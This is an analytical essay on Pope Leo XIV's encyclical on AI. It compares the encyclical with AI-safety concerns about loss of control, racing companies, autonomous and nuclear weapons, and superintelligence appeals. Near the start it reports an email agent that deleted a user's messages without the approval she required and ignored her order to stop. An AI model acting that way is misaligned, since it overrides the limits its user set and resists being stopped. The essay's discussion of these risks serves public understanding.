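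A small accident in February 2026 shows the difference. Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. By her account on X, it began deleting her emails anyway and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop. She had to run to her computer to shut it down. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Yue thought her real inbox was so large that the program had to compress its record of the conversation and lost her instruction in the process.

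Nobody disagreed about values here. Yue was both the user and the person whose interests were at stake, and any assembly would have approved her rule, so wider consultation would not have saved the emails. The agent needed no malice or understanding to do the damage, which is further evidence against inferring safety from paragraph 99.

Yue's accident is evidence only that a clear and uncontroversial order can fail, even when an expert gives it. It does not prove that AI systems have hidden aims. If her explanation is correct, the fault was mundane and better software could fix it. She also managed to stop the agent. Researchers worry more about a system that still has the instruction but disregards it and makes itself hard to switch off.

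Leo's objection would matter more if engineers solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what they are told. Solving that problem alone could make the concentration of power worse, because a perfectly obedient system would do whatever its owner wanted, and a dictator could use millions of them as police officers who never refused an order. But agreement about values would be useless if the systems did not follow them. Leo has noticed a danger that engineers can easily neglect, though he writes as though they had already solved the technical problem.

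### What "disarming" AI means

In paragraph 110, Leo writes that AI "needs to be disarmed", the phrase that drew most attention. He wants to free AI from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he describes as economic and cognitive as well as military. He also discusses armies giving up certain weapons in a later chapter. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council interprets the phrase as a call for people to discard the mentality of domination in the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial power.

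At the launch, Leo acknowledged that the word was forceful. He said the moment called for language capable of "awakening consciences", according to the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*. He had heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons and about algorithms that could deny people healthcare, jobs or security based on prejudiced data. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* says he wants governments and technology leaders to act before AI weakens human relationships, critical thinking and peace.

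None of these is a fear of losing control of AI, but the passage comes closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything else in the chapter. Many of these researchers think competition is the main reason a company might release or deploy a system it suspects is unsafe. Its managers may want another six months of testing but believe a rival would use the time to overtake them. The rival's managers reason the same way, so both companies hurry, although both would prefer that neither did. Leo condemns a race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", and someone who feared human extinction from AI could condemn it in the same words.

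In *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, the futurist John-Clark Levin reads the call to disarm as direct support for international efforts on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Levin quotes Leo's remark at the launch that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone.

He is right that the two aims point the same way. But Leo opposes the race because of the attitude behind it and because it leaves so many people out. If all the leading companies merged and slowed down, the race would be over, but Leo would still object to their power, and a safety researcher would still want to know whether their systems were under control. Having more time would make that easier to find out, but someone would still have to do the research.

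Leo says little about how to end a race that each participant is afraid to leave first. If a change of heart leads one company to drop out, a less scrupulous one could take the lead. In paragraph 200, in the chapter on war, he calls for a shared framework, including an international one, to "curb the technological arms race". That is the right kind of remedy, but he doesn't say what the framework would contain.

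### What the encyclical leaves out

*Magnifica Humanitas* never uses the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". In the letter, Leo does not discuss human extinction caused by AI or a system that people can no longer correct or stop, and he does not mention biological weapons made with the help of AI. He writes often about the concentration of power but never considers whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

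Leo does write about other very large-scale dangers, including nuclear weapons. He also criticises transhumanism and posthumanism, movements whose followers hope to use technology to exceed human limits. He notes their presence in "some centers of technological power" and defends those limits as something that helps people grow. This is the closest he comes to discussing the ambitions of companies trying to build superintelligence. He considers whether people should want to exceed human limits, but not what would happen to everyone if machines exceeded them.

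The Vatican had gone further sixteen months earlier. *Antiqua et Nova*, its 2025 note on AI, said that many researchers aim to build AGI and that some expect superintelligence to follow. In a passage on weapons, the note said some researchers fear that such technology poses an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity, and added that this danger "demands serious attention". Leo quotes the same note in his chapter on work, so he and his advisers almost certainly knew about the subject.

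Leo may have left out loss of control and biological weapons because popes write encyclicals to last. People still read *Rerum Novarum* after 135 years, and a confident forecast about superintelligence could look foolish after five. But he could have addressed both without making a forecast. In paragraph 151 he calls the fear of a rapid loss of jobs legitimate without giving a date or a probability, and he could have said the same about the fear of losing control of AI. A sentence condemning the use of AI to develop biological weapons would have required even less speculation.

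Catholic Answers' *Hot Takes on Pope Leo and AI* defends the encyclical against its critics in general by pointing to Leo's disclaimer in paragraph 97 and to the difference between a technical manual and a moral encyclical. This is a good reason to leave out how to test a model, but a weaker one for leaving out the largest harm that prominent scientists attribute to AI, especially since paragraph 101 discusses AI's effects on the environment.

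A reader of Mowshowitz's post offers a theological explanation. Christians expect history to end with the Second Coming, and a machine takeover is hard to fit into that story. This explanation seems unlikely, because popes have warned about nuclear war for decades, even though a nuclear war that killed everyone would raise the same difficulty.

Häggström's explanation, that Leo does not believe AI could become capable enough to threaten humanity, fits the text better. Leo does not quite say this in paragraph 99, where he describes AI only in the present tense. But he nearly equates lacking an inner life with lacking ability, so readers could easily think he rules out a machine more capable than people. Leo has not explained the omission, so Häggström's explanation remains a guess.

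### How AI safety writers and Catholics received it

Häggström hopes the Church will join a wider alliance against what he regards as the recklessness of the leading AI companies. He says he could readily forgive Leo's treatment of work, which he finds superficial, for the sake of that alliance. He considers the encyclical's silence about existential risk a worse flaw, because it implies that the danger is too remote to take seriously. A pope's silence does not establish Catholic teaching, but a legislator who reads the encyclical for a list of AI's dangers will not find existential risk on it.

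*What the Pope got wrong* (2026), published in Transformer, which covers AI and its politics, praises Leo's advice on surveillance and his criticism of the AI race. Its main complaint is that the encyclical reads at times like an AI ethics paper from 2022, with its attention to biased algorithms, water use and data ownership. It argues that Leo recommends retraining because he does not take transformative AI seriously, and that retraining could cope only with small-scale unemployment. It also contrasts him with Paolo Benanti, a friar and Vatican adviser on AI, who had written in Transformer that superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight".

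Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, had a similar reaction. In a post quoted in The Verge Today's *Pope ai encyclical tech industry reactions* (2026), he wished that Leo were "less enamored of the traditional academia/civil society talking points". He wanted guidance on what people should do "as we are eclipsed as the smartest entities on the planet". That question is about meaning as much as safety, and a pope is better placed to answer it than to estimate the probability of a disaster. Leo has the beginnings of an answer, because he bases human worth on existing rather than on intelligence, but he does not apply it to a world in which people are less capable than machines.

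Mowshowitz is glad that Leo takes AI seriously and thinks more people with influence should speak up, even when he disagrees with them. He agrees with Leo that people can steer the technology and should not leave it to market incentives. But he thinks Leo's call to curb an arms race has "the wrong target" and should apply to the most advanced AI in general. He reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who spoke at the launch, endorsed the encyclical but disagreed with paragraph 99.

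Others welcomed what disappointed these writers. Despite its headline, UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) calls the letter "timely, bold and extremely sensible" and approves of Leo's denial that AI has intelligence in the human sense. It borrows the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", meaning dire warnings that work as advertising, and applies it to AI executives who publicly worry about their own products. Some executives may well exaggerate to promote their products, but that is a poor explanation of why people with nothing to sell, such as Häggström, have the same fears.

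Catholic commentators mostly judged the letter by other standards. The experts in the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026) praised Leo for evaluating AI by subsidiarity, solidarity and the common good. Catholic Answers was more concerned with the charge of socialism, which Mowshowitz also makes, and replied that Leo's principles have deep roots in Scripture and earlier theology. The Catholic Herald's survey of reactions (2026) commended the technology site TechCrunch's remark that "AI is the hook" and that Leo's real subjects are older. On that view, his omission of superintelligence is less surprising, because it had no counterpart in 1891.

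Häggström considers it very likely that AI generated large parts of the encyclical, citing analyses by two other writers, one of whom thought the tool was probably Anthropic's Claude. The Catholic commentator David Engels, writing on the day of publication, thought there was very little concrete evidence for this. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, and Leo is responsible for the text he signed, whoever drafted it. But if a chatbot helped draft the encyclical, a company's choices about that chatbot's values may have influenced a papal letter without its readers knowing. Leo warns about this kind of hidden influence in paragraph 107.

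## Autonomous and nuclear weapons

Leo does worry about people losing control of AI weapons. On the day he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, he warned of "increasingly autonomous weapons systems practically beyond human reach to govern effectively", according to JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*. He thinks letting a machine choose whom to kill violates human dignity, and he fears such machines will make wars easier to start and harder to stop. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe could reject his view of dignity and still want most of the rules he asks for.

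### What Leo asks of armies

A widely used definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions. According to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, autonomous weapons select targets and use force against them without human intervention, so their users probably will not know whom or what they will strike. A drone that searches a district for men with rifles and fires when its software finds one is autonomous in this sense, but a missile is not if a soldier chose the building it hits. Governments have not agreed on a legal definition, as Angelus News points out, and some people also use the term for weapons that a person supervises.

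Leo discusses war in paragraphs 182 to 200 of the encyclical. He writes that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal or irreversible decisions to artificial systems, and that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, as The Nation Thailand reports. The word "irreversible" extends the rule beyond killing. For example, an AI system that destroyed another country's early-warning satellites might kill nobody at first, but the government that used it could not undo the attack.

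*Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, a summary from the United States bishops' conference (USCCB), lists three requirements that Leo sets for governments in paragraph 200. A clear chain of responsibility must always lead to a human being, armies must not delegate lethal force to automated processes, and countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) quotes Leo's call for human control to be "effective, self-aware and responsible".

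In paragraph 225 Leo also warns about cyberattacks and escalation. The Holy See Mission had already told the United Nations that cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and food distribution networks were increasing, and had supported international norms to deal with them.

"Effective" and "self-aware" human control is a demanding standard. A law that only required a person to approve each strike would be easy to satisfy. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each suspected militant whom a program called Lavender had marked for attack. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, a person approved every strike, but few people would call that effective control.

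Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that oversight must cover a weapon's entire life, not just the moment of attack. It would include how engineers choose the weapon's training data and where commanders decide to send it, since an officer with only 20 seconds cannot correct their mistakes.

Leo would prefer that nobody fought at all, and in paragraph 192 he calls dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness "far more effective and capable tools" for resolving conflicts. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny said in Sofia in November 2026 that the Pope considers just-war theory, the Church's traditional conditions for fighting a war, outdated. Vatican diplomats have kept that argument out of the talks on autonomous weapons. They do not dispute a country's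 right to defend itself, which is sensible because very few governments would sign a treaty that denied it.

### If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers

If a drone mistook civilians for fighters half as often as trained infantry do, many opponents of autonomous weapons would have to drop their objection. Aleteia's *AI weapons should never be used in war says Vatican* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons because today's best systems are "simply not reliable enough". His reason would no longer apply if the systems became reliable, and AI has been improving quickly.

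Leo's argument from dignity would still apply. A soldier who aims at a man may notice that he is wounded, or surrendering, or about fifteen years old, and decide not to shoot. Software can learn to detect a white flag and hold fire, perhaps more dependably than a frightened soldier. But Leo holds that AI understands nothing it produces, so on his view the drone would not know that its target was a person. He argues that every human being has a worth that nothing can reduce, and that only someone able to recognise that worth may decide to end a life.

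The Holy See applied this to the laws of war in a working paper for the UN talks in November 2026. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. The paper attributes both judgments to "unique and irreplaceable human virtues" (translated from InfoVaticana's Spanish summary). People without religious beliefs can hold a similar view. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, objects that whoever authorises an autonomous weapon never has to "look the killing in the eye".

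An artillery crew twenty kilometres away does not see its victims either, but the Church can answer that an officer chose the target and can stand trial for it. Landmines are a closer parallel to autonomous weapons, because a mine kills whoever steps on it, and the Church has long wanted them banned.

The objection is harder to answer when it is made on behalf of civilians. If the drone really made half as many mistakes, an army that refused to use it would kill more bystanders, and they have dignity too. Leo could reply that some acts are wrong whatever they prevent, as the Church teaches about torture. That reply is consistent, but civilians under attack would probably prefer the more accurate weapon. The argument from dignity is most convincing against machines that target people by their appearance or behaviour, and least convincing against machines that shoot down missiles.

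### Wars that start too easily or grow too fast

Leo's other reasons concern consequences, and they would matter even to someone who saw nothing special in a human decision to kill. Angelus News quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons make war "more 'feasible' and less subject to human control". A government that sends machines instead of conscripts has fewer deaths to justify to voters. In February 2026 a Holy See representative named Pacho argued similarly that the burden of responsibility vanishes when machines do the fighting, "dangerously lowering the threshold for conflict". Altieri (2026), in *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, reports that Pacho wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of autonomous weapons.

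Speed is another danger. The Holy See warned in its November paper that unforeseen interactions between opposing sides' algorithms "could trigger a rapid and uncontrollable escalation", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped push the Dow Jones index down by almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, though nobody had intended a crash. Prices began to recover after a safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in one key contract for five seconds. Two armies whose drones were firing at each other would have no outside body to impose a pause.

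Nuclear weapons make the stakes much higher. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Software built to act on the signal within seconds might have treated it as genuine. Another officer might also have trusted the computer, so this one case does not prove that people always do better, but it does show the value of having time to question a warning.

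In July 2026 the Vatican promoted a Rome declaration aimed at limiting the military use of AI, keeping it from controlling nuclear weapons and advancing nuclear disarmament, according to InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional* (2026). The main reason to keep AI away from nuclear launches is that having a human in charge makes nuclear war less likely. Dignity matters little to this argument, because a nuclear war would kill as many people if a president began it after careful thought as it would if a program began it by mistake.

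People who fear losing control of AI have much the same worry about a system that acts faster than anyone can stop it. Leo came close to stating this worry in general terms on 30 October 2026, when he wrote on X that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He went on to discuss weapons, but the sentence would also apply to an AI system that ran a laboratory or a power grid. His statement goes further than anything in the encyclical's chapter on technology.

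### Existential risk in *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican used the language of catastrophe before Leo became pope. *Antiqua et Nova*, the January 2025 note on AI from its doctrine and culture departments, discusses war in paragraphs 98 to 103. The section begins with the Church's teaching that peace is more than the absence of war, and quotes Francis's worry that remote-controlled weapons give people a "cold and detached approach" to fighting. It argues that autonomous weapons make war more viable, which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort, and that they could set off a destabilising arms race. It repeats Francis's call to prohibit their use.

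The phrase "existential risk" appears in paragraph 101, where the two departments say it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of destruction on a large scale. They gave no argument for this, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell has. A million rifles need a million soldiers, whereas a few people could launch a million autonomous drones. Enough drones that each kill one person could therefore amount to a weapon of mass destruction.

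The departments wanted people to take this fear seriously, but they attributed it to "some AI researchers" and did not present it as their own forecast. Some press reports obscured this distinction. For instance, Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) gives the impression that Francis himself had called the weapons an existential risk.

In paragraph 102, the departments qualified the warning by describing the risks from AI itself as "theoretical" and calling misuse by people with bad intentions "the more immediate and pressing concern". This resembles the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from what people are already doing with AI, but the departments thought both deserved attention.

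The note hardly extends existential risk beyond weapons. "Such technology" in paragraph 101 refers to machines built to kill. Many researchers who fear extinction are worried about a broader range of systems, including unarmed ones that a company might build to do research or run its computers. Paragraph 104 comes closest to this concern. There the departments observed that people are in some cases "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. They also mentioned AI that would match or surpass human intelligence. But these remarks come in a passage about religion. The departments feared idolatry, in which people would worship a superhuman machine, and did not consider whether such a machine might harm people.

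*Antiqua et Nova* is still evidence that extinction is not too speculative a subject for the Church. Francis approved its call for Catholics to take the fear seriously, but he did not endorse any estimate of how likely extinction is.

### The Church's record on nuclear arms

The Church has also addressed the threat that nuclear weapons pose to all of humanity. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris*, which called for a ban on nuclear weapons and for disarmament by agreement, with effective inspection. He also raised the danger of losing control, twenty years before Petrov's false alarm. He found it hard to believe that anyone would deliberately start a nuclear war, but he warned that one could begin through "some chance and unforeseen circumstance".

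For a long time the Church opposed using nuclear weapons more firmly than having them. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned the indiscriminate destruction of whole cities as a crime against God and humanity. But John Paul II told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence, meaning the threat to retaliate, could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. Francis ended this tolerance in November 2017, when he condemned even possessing nuclear weapons.

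By then 122 countries had voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess or threaten to use them. The Holy See signed and ratified it in September 2017, on the first day it could. It has not softened its language since. At a meeting on the older Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2024, its representative, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, spoke of the "existential threat" from nuclear weapons and argued that modern arsenals were making deterrence less stable, according to Pax Christi USA's *Holy See issues new statement at the second PrepCom* (2024).

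These efforts changed Catholic teaching and helped to produce a treaty that now binds more than 70 countries, but they did not persuade any of the nine nuclear-armed states to join it. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because of decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended. There is little evidence that papal appeals led to the dismantling of any warheads.

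According to The Nation Thailand, Leo likens the need to govern AI to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament in his encyclical. Earlier popes condemned nuclear weapons without calculating the odds of nuclear war, so Leo had a precedent for warning about loss of control over AI without estimating how likely it is.

The comparison is a weaker guide to how quickly the Church will persuade people. People in 1963 knew what an atomic bomb did to a city because two had been bombed, but experts still disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is possible. The prohibition treaty also came 54 years after John XXIII's letter, far longer than most forecasters expect AI to take to become very capable.

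### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments negotiate about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The Holy See has asked for a ban there for more than a decade. In 2023 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, urged world leaders at the UN to begin work on a binding agreement and observe a moratorium until they finished it, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). The Holy See Mission (2025) backed a legally binding prohibition by 2026, the deadline proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

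Pressure grew before the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Silverman reports that in August Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". In October Leo asked the governments due to meet there to take concrete steps to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026)).

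In its working paper, the Holy See called for an immediate moratorium, followed by a binding treaty. The treaty would ban weapons that target people or that users can expect to cause accidental casualties, and regulate the rest. The Holy See also revived a 2021 Vatican proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI development, InfoVaticana reports. Such an organisation could be useful for much more than regulating weapons.

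Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Most countries were sympathetic, but the convention works by consensus, so a single government can stop an agreement. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The delegates had to meet informally.

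The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules. Some of the countries that had pushed for a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared the talks would produce nothing.

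At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a group of government experts reporting in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could turn out to be binding or optional. The compromise did not meet Guterres's deadline or include the moratorium or treaty that the Holy See wanted.

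Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less positively. One critic was Max Tegmark, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risk of an AI catastrophe. He complained that governments had settled for talking about the problem "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Tegmark and the Pope wanted much the same thing from the Geneva talks, although they have very different fears about AI.

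### Whether a ban would bind only those who obey it

Critics of a treaty argue that law-abiding countries would give up autonomous weapons while their enemies kept them. This is a practical concern in Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, making a drone that can finish an attack alone much more useful. A country that renounced such drones could lose soldiers and territory to one that did not.

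Cheating would also be easy. A drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't only in its software, which an army could change overnight. Nuclear weapons are harder to hide, because satellites can photograph missile silos and the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs takes large plants to make. Even countries that obey a treaty may leave it when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began withdrawing from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines in 2025 because of the danger from Russia.

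Some Catholics share these worries. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) places his faith and his profession on opposite sides of "a moral and spiritual battlefield".

But the mine treaty also shows that an incomplete ban can reduce harm. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet most other countries stopped making mines, the legal trade almost disappeared, and recorded casualties fell by more than half in about fifteen years, though they have risen again since. In 1995 the same convention that met in Geneva banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had adopted them widely, and all three of those powers accepted the ban. They gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous drones are far more valuable, so the mine treaty is probably the better guide to how a ban on them would work.

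The Holy See's proposal is also narrower than its critics may assume. It would ban machines that target people, but a country could probably keep an autonomous system that shot down missiles over empty ground, subject to regulation. Although this would not help an infantry unit that faced a swarm of armed drones and had no similar weapons, it would let a threatened country keep some of its most useful defences.

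The argument from consequences depends heavily on which countries sign a treaty, because a government that wants to avoid an arms race gains little by being the only one to stay out. After Geneva, it has no reason to expect Russia or the United States to stay out too. The argument from dignity applies whatever other countries do. An enemy's use of torture does not permit an army to torture prisoners, and on Leo's view an enemy's use of machines to hunt people does not permit an army to do the same, even if refusing makes the war harder to win.

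## The Vatican's contacts with researchers who warn of catastrophe

Max Tegmark had been in touch with the Vatican for more than a year when he complained about the Geneva compromise. In September 2025 he helped write an appeal asking Leo XIV and world leaders to stop the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) until scientists agree that it can be done safely. In October 2026 he returned for a meeting that his Future of Life Institute had organised with one of the pope's academies. Leo has thanked such visitors for sharing their concerns, but he has not called for a ban on superintelligence. He made his strongest statement in September 2026, when he told journalists on a flight from Metz to Rome that people should take seriously the warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

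These contacts began before Leo became pope. In 2024 Francis appointed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. A year earlier Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The appeal of September 2025

The World Meeting on Human Fraternity is an annual event inspired by *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical. Its promoters include St Peter's Basilica and the Fratelli Tutti Foundation, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). The third meeting, on 12 and 13 September 2025, had 15 round tables on subjects from agriculture to sport, including one on AI.

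LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025) is an account of the work by one of the people at that table. The foundation started the project after Leo's election, and the Italian journalist Riccardo Luna spent about 100 days bringing the group together. After several online meetings, most of them met in Rome and went through the text line by line. They argued, at times heatedly, about new terms such as "superintelligence" and even commas.

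*Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), a copy of the appeal, lists 18 drafters. They include Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have all warned of catastrophe. Paolo Benanti, the friar who had advised Francis on AI, was the scientific coordinator. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) reports that Abeba Birhane, who directs the university's AI Accountability Lab, also took part. But she is best known for research on harms that AI already causes, such as the effects of racist material in training data.

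The appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, shows the influence of both groups. It says AI "is already causing significant harm" by widening inequality, concentrating power and damaging the environment. It urges scientists and companies to listen to data workers and protect the most vulnerable, which is close to the preferential option for the poor. It also claims a right to live free of AI, which, according to LeggeZero, might oblige a hospital or a tax office to offer people a human alternative.

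The authors were much stricter on superintelligence than Leo has ever been. They called it morally unacceptable to build uncontrollable systems and wanted the law to forbid it. They wrote that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence without "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "clear and broad public consent". They also asked for a binding treaty and an independent institution to enforce it. LeggeZero compares this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency and imagines its inspectors visiting large AI laboratories.

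These conditions would be hard to meet. Scientists disagree about whether anyone could control a system more intelligent than people, so the ban might last for decades. The proposal does not specify how to measure consensus or consent, or whether the consent of Americans would be enough for a system that could affect everyone. Still, it goes well beyond asking companies to be careful.

That week the activist Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, demanding a worldwide moratorium. LeggeZero says the drafters had not heard of him, so both apparently arrived at similar demands independently.

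Leo spoke to participants in the fraternity meeting on 12 September. He called for a "covenant of humanity" founded on care, and criticised war, contempt for migrants and a society that values profit above people. Religion News Service's report on the speech quotes no remarks about AI. The appeal was addressed to Leo, so it shows what its authors wanted from a pope, not what he believed. Benanti's role does not change this, because a papal adviser has no authority to teach on a pope's behalf.

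Tegmark told Religion News Service that he would be "delighted" if Leo wrote an encyclical making clear that AI should be "our tool, not our master". Leo published an encyclical on AI eight months later but did not mention superintelligence in it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement that also opposed building superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* names Bengio, Hinton, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former American national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. Benanti reportedly signed too. His signature would add little to what he had already endorsed in September, and it would not commit the Holy See.

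### Chris Olah at the launch of the encyclical

Popes usually leave cardinals to present their encyclicals, but Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* himself on 25 May 2026. The other speakers were two cardinals, the theologians Anna Rowlands and Léocadie Lushombo, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah leads the company's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He is a billionaire and a self-declared atheist (Fortune, 2026).

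In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) began by saying that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He pointed to the need to make money and keep up with rivals, pressure from governments, and the pride and ambition of the people who run the companies. He thinks these incentives influence even people who sincerely want to do good, so he wanted critics outside the companies to pay close attention and "say hard things".

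He asked for the Church's help with three problems:

- AI may displace workers on a very large scale, and the countries developing it are few and rich. Olah said there was no mechanism for sharing the gains with the rest of the world.
- Parents already worry about what AI will do to their children's minds. He thought religious traditions had more to say than any laboratory about how families could flourish once AI is everywhere.
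- His team keeps finding states inside AI models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He said he did not know what this meant and wanted people to keep thinking about it.

Olah said that engineers grow AI models rather than design them, and that the models remain partly mysterious even to the people who train them. Researchers who fear a catastrophe often start from the same facts, but Olah used them to argue that choosing a model's character is a question for religion, philosophy and society as well as for computer scientists. He did not mention human extinction, biological weapons or AI escaping human control.

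Olah, a prominent safety researcher, spoke at the launch before the pope and the world's press, and the most concrete danger he described was mass unemployment. He may have chosen subjects on which the Church could be most useful. He may also have thought that a warning about extinction would dominate the headlines. His presence at the launch is not evidence that Leo shared the fear of extinction, or even that Olah raised it with him.

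In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) thanked Olah "in a special way" and accepted his invitation "to walk together". He said the Church had no technical answers and did not want to replace the experts. He told the audience, "Let's not fear artificial intelligence", but he also wanted people to be vigilant and quoted St Paul's advice not to "sleep as others do".

Olah and Leo disagreed about what AI models are. Leo had written in paragraph 99 of the encyclical that AI feels neither joy nor pain, whereas Olah wanted to keep open the question of whether a model's internal states mean anything. Olah did not have to agree with the encyclical to be invited to speak.

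### The Vatican's commission on AI

In May 2026, shortly before the encyclical appeared, Leo also approved an Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its members represent four Vatican dicasteries (human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication) and three pontifical academies (life, sciences, and social sciences).

The commission's main job is to help these bodies work together and share information about their AI projects, including policies for using AI within the Holy See. It also promotes dialogue, but its stated remit does not single out catastrophic risk. It has no power over AI companies, and a commission of this kind could not test whether a new model was dangerous.

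Leo later told journalists that the commission began as a way to coordinate AI use in Vatican City and examine its risks and benefits. He said people from many fields had contacted the Vatican about AI since the encyclical, according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026).

The Rome declaration of July 2026, on AI and nuclear weapons, came out of a three-day assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts that the Vatican hosted in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) notes that the assembly was explicitly framed as an outgrowth of the encyclical. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the participants wanted a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. Under that wording, a government could defend its own use of AI as careful. Although the Vatican hosted the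 assembly, the declaration expresses the views of its signatories and is not Catholic teaching.

### What Leo said on the flight from Metz

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Silverman reports. Anthropic replied that it had been open about the risks and that its models had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to *Pope Leo XIV says he’s not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026).

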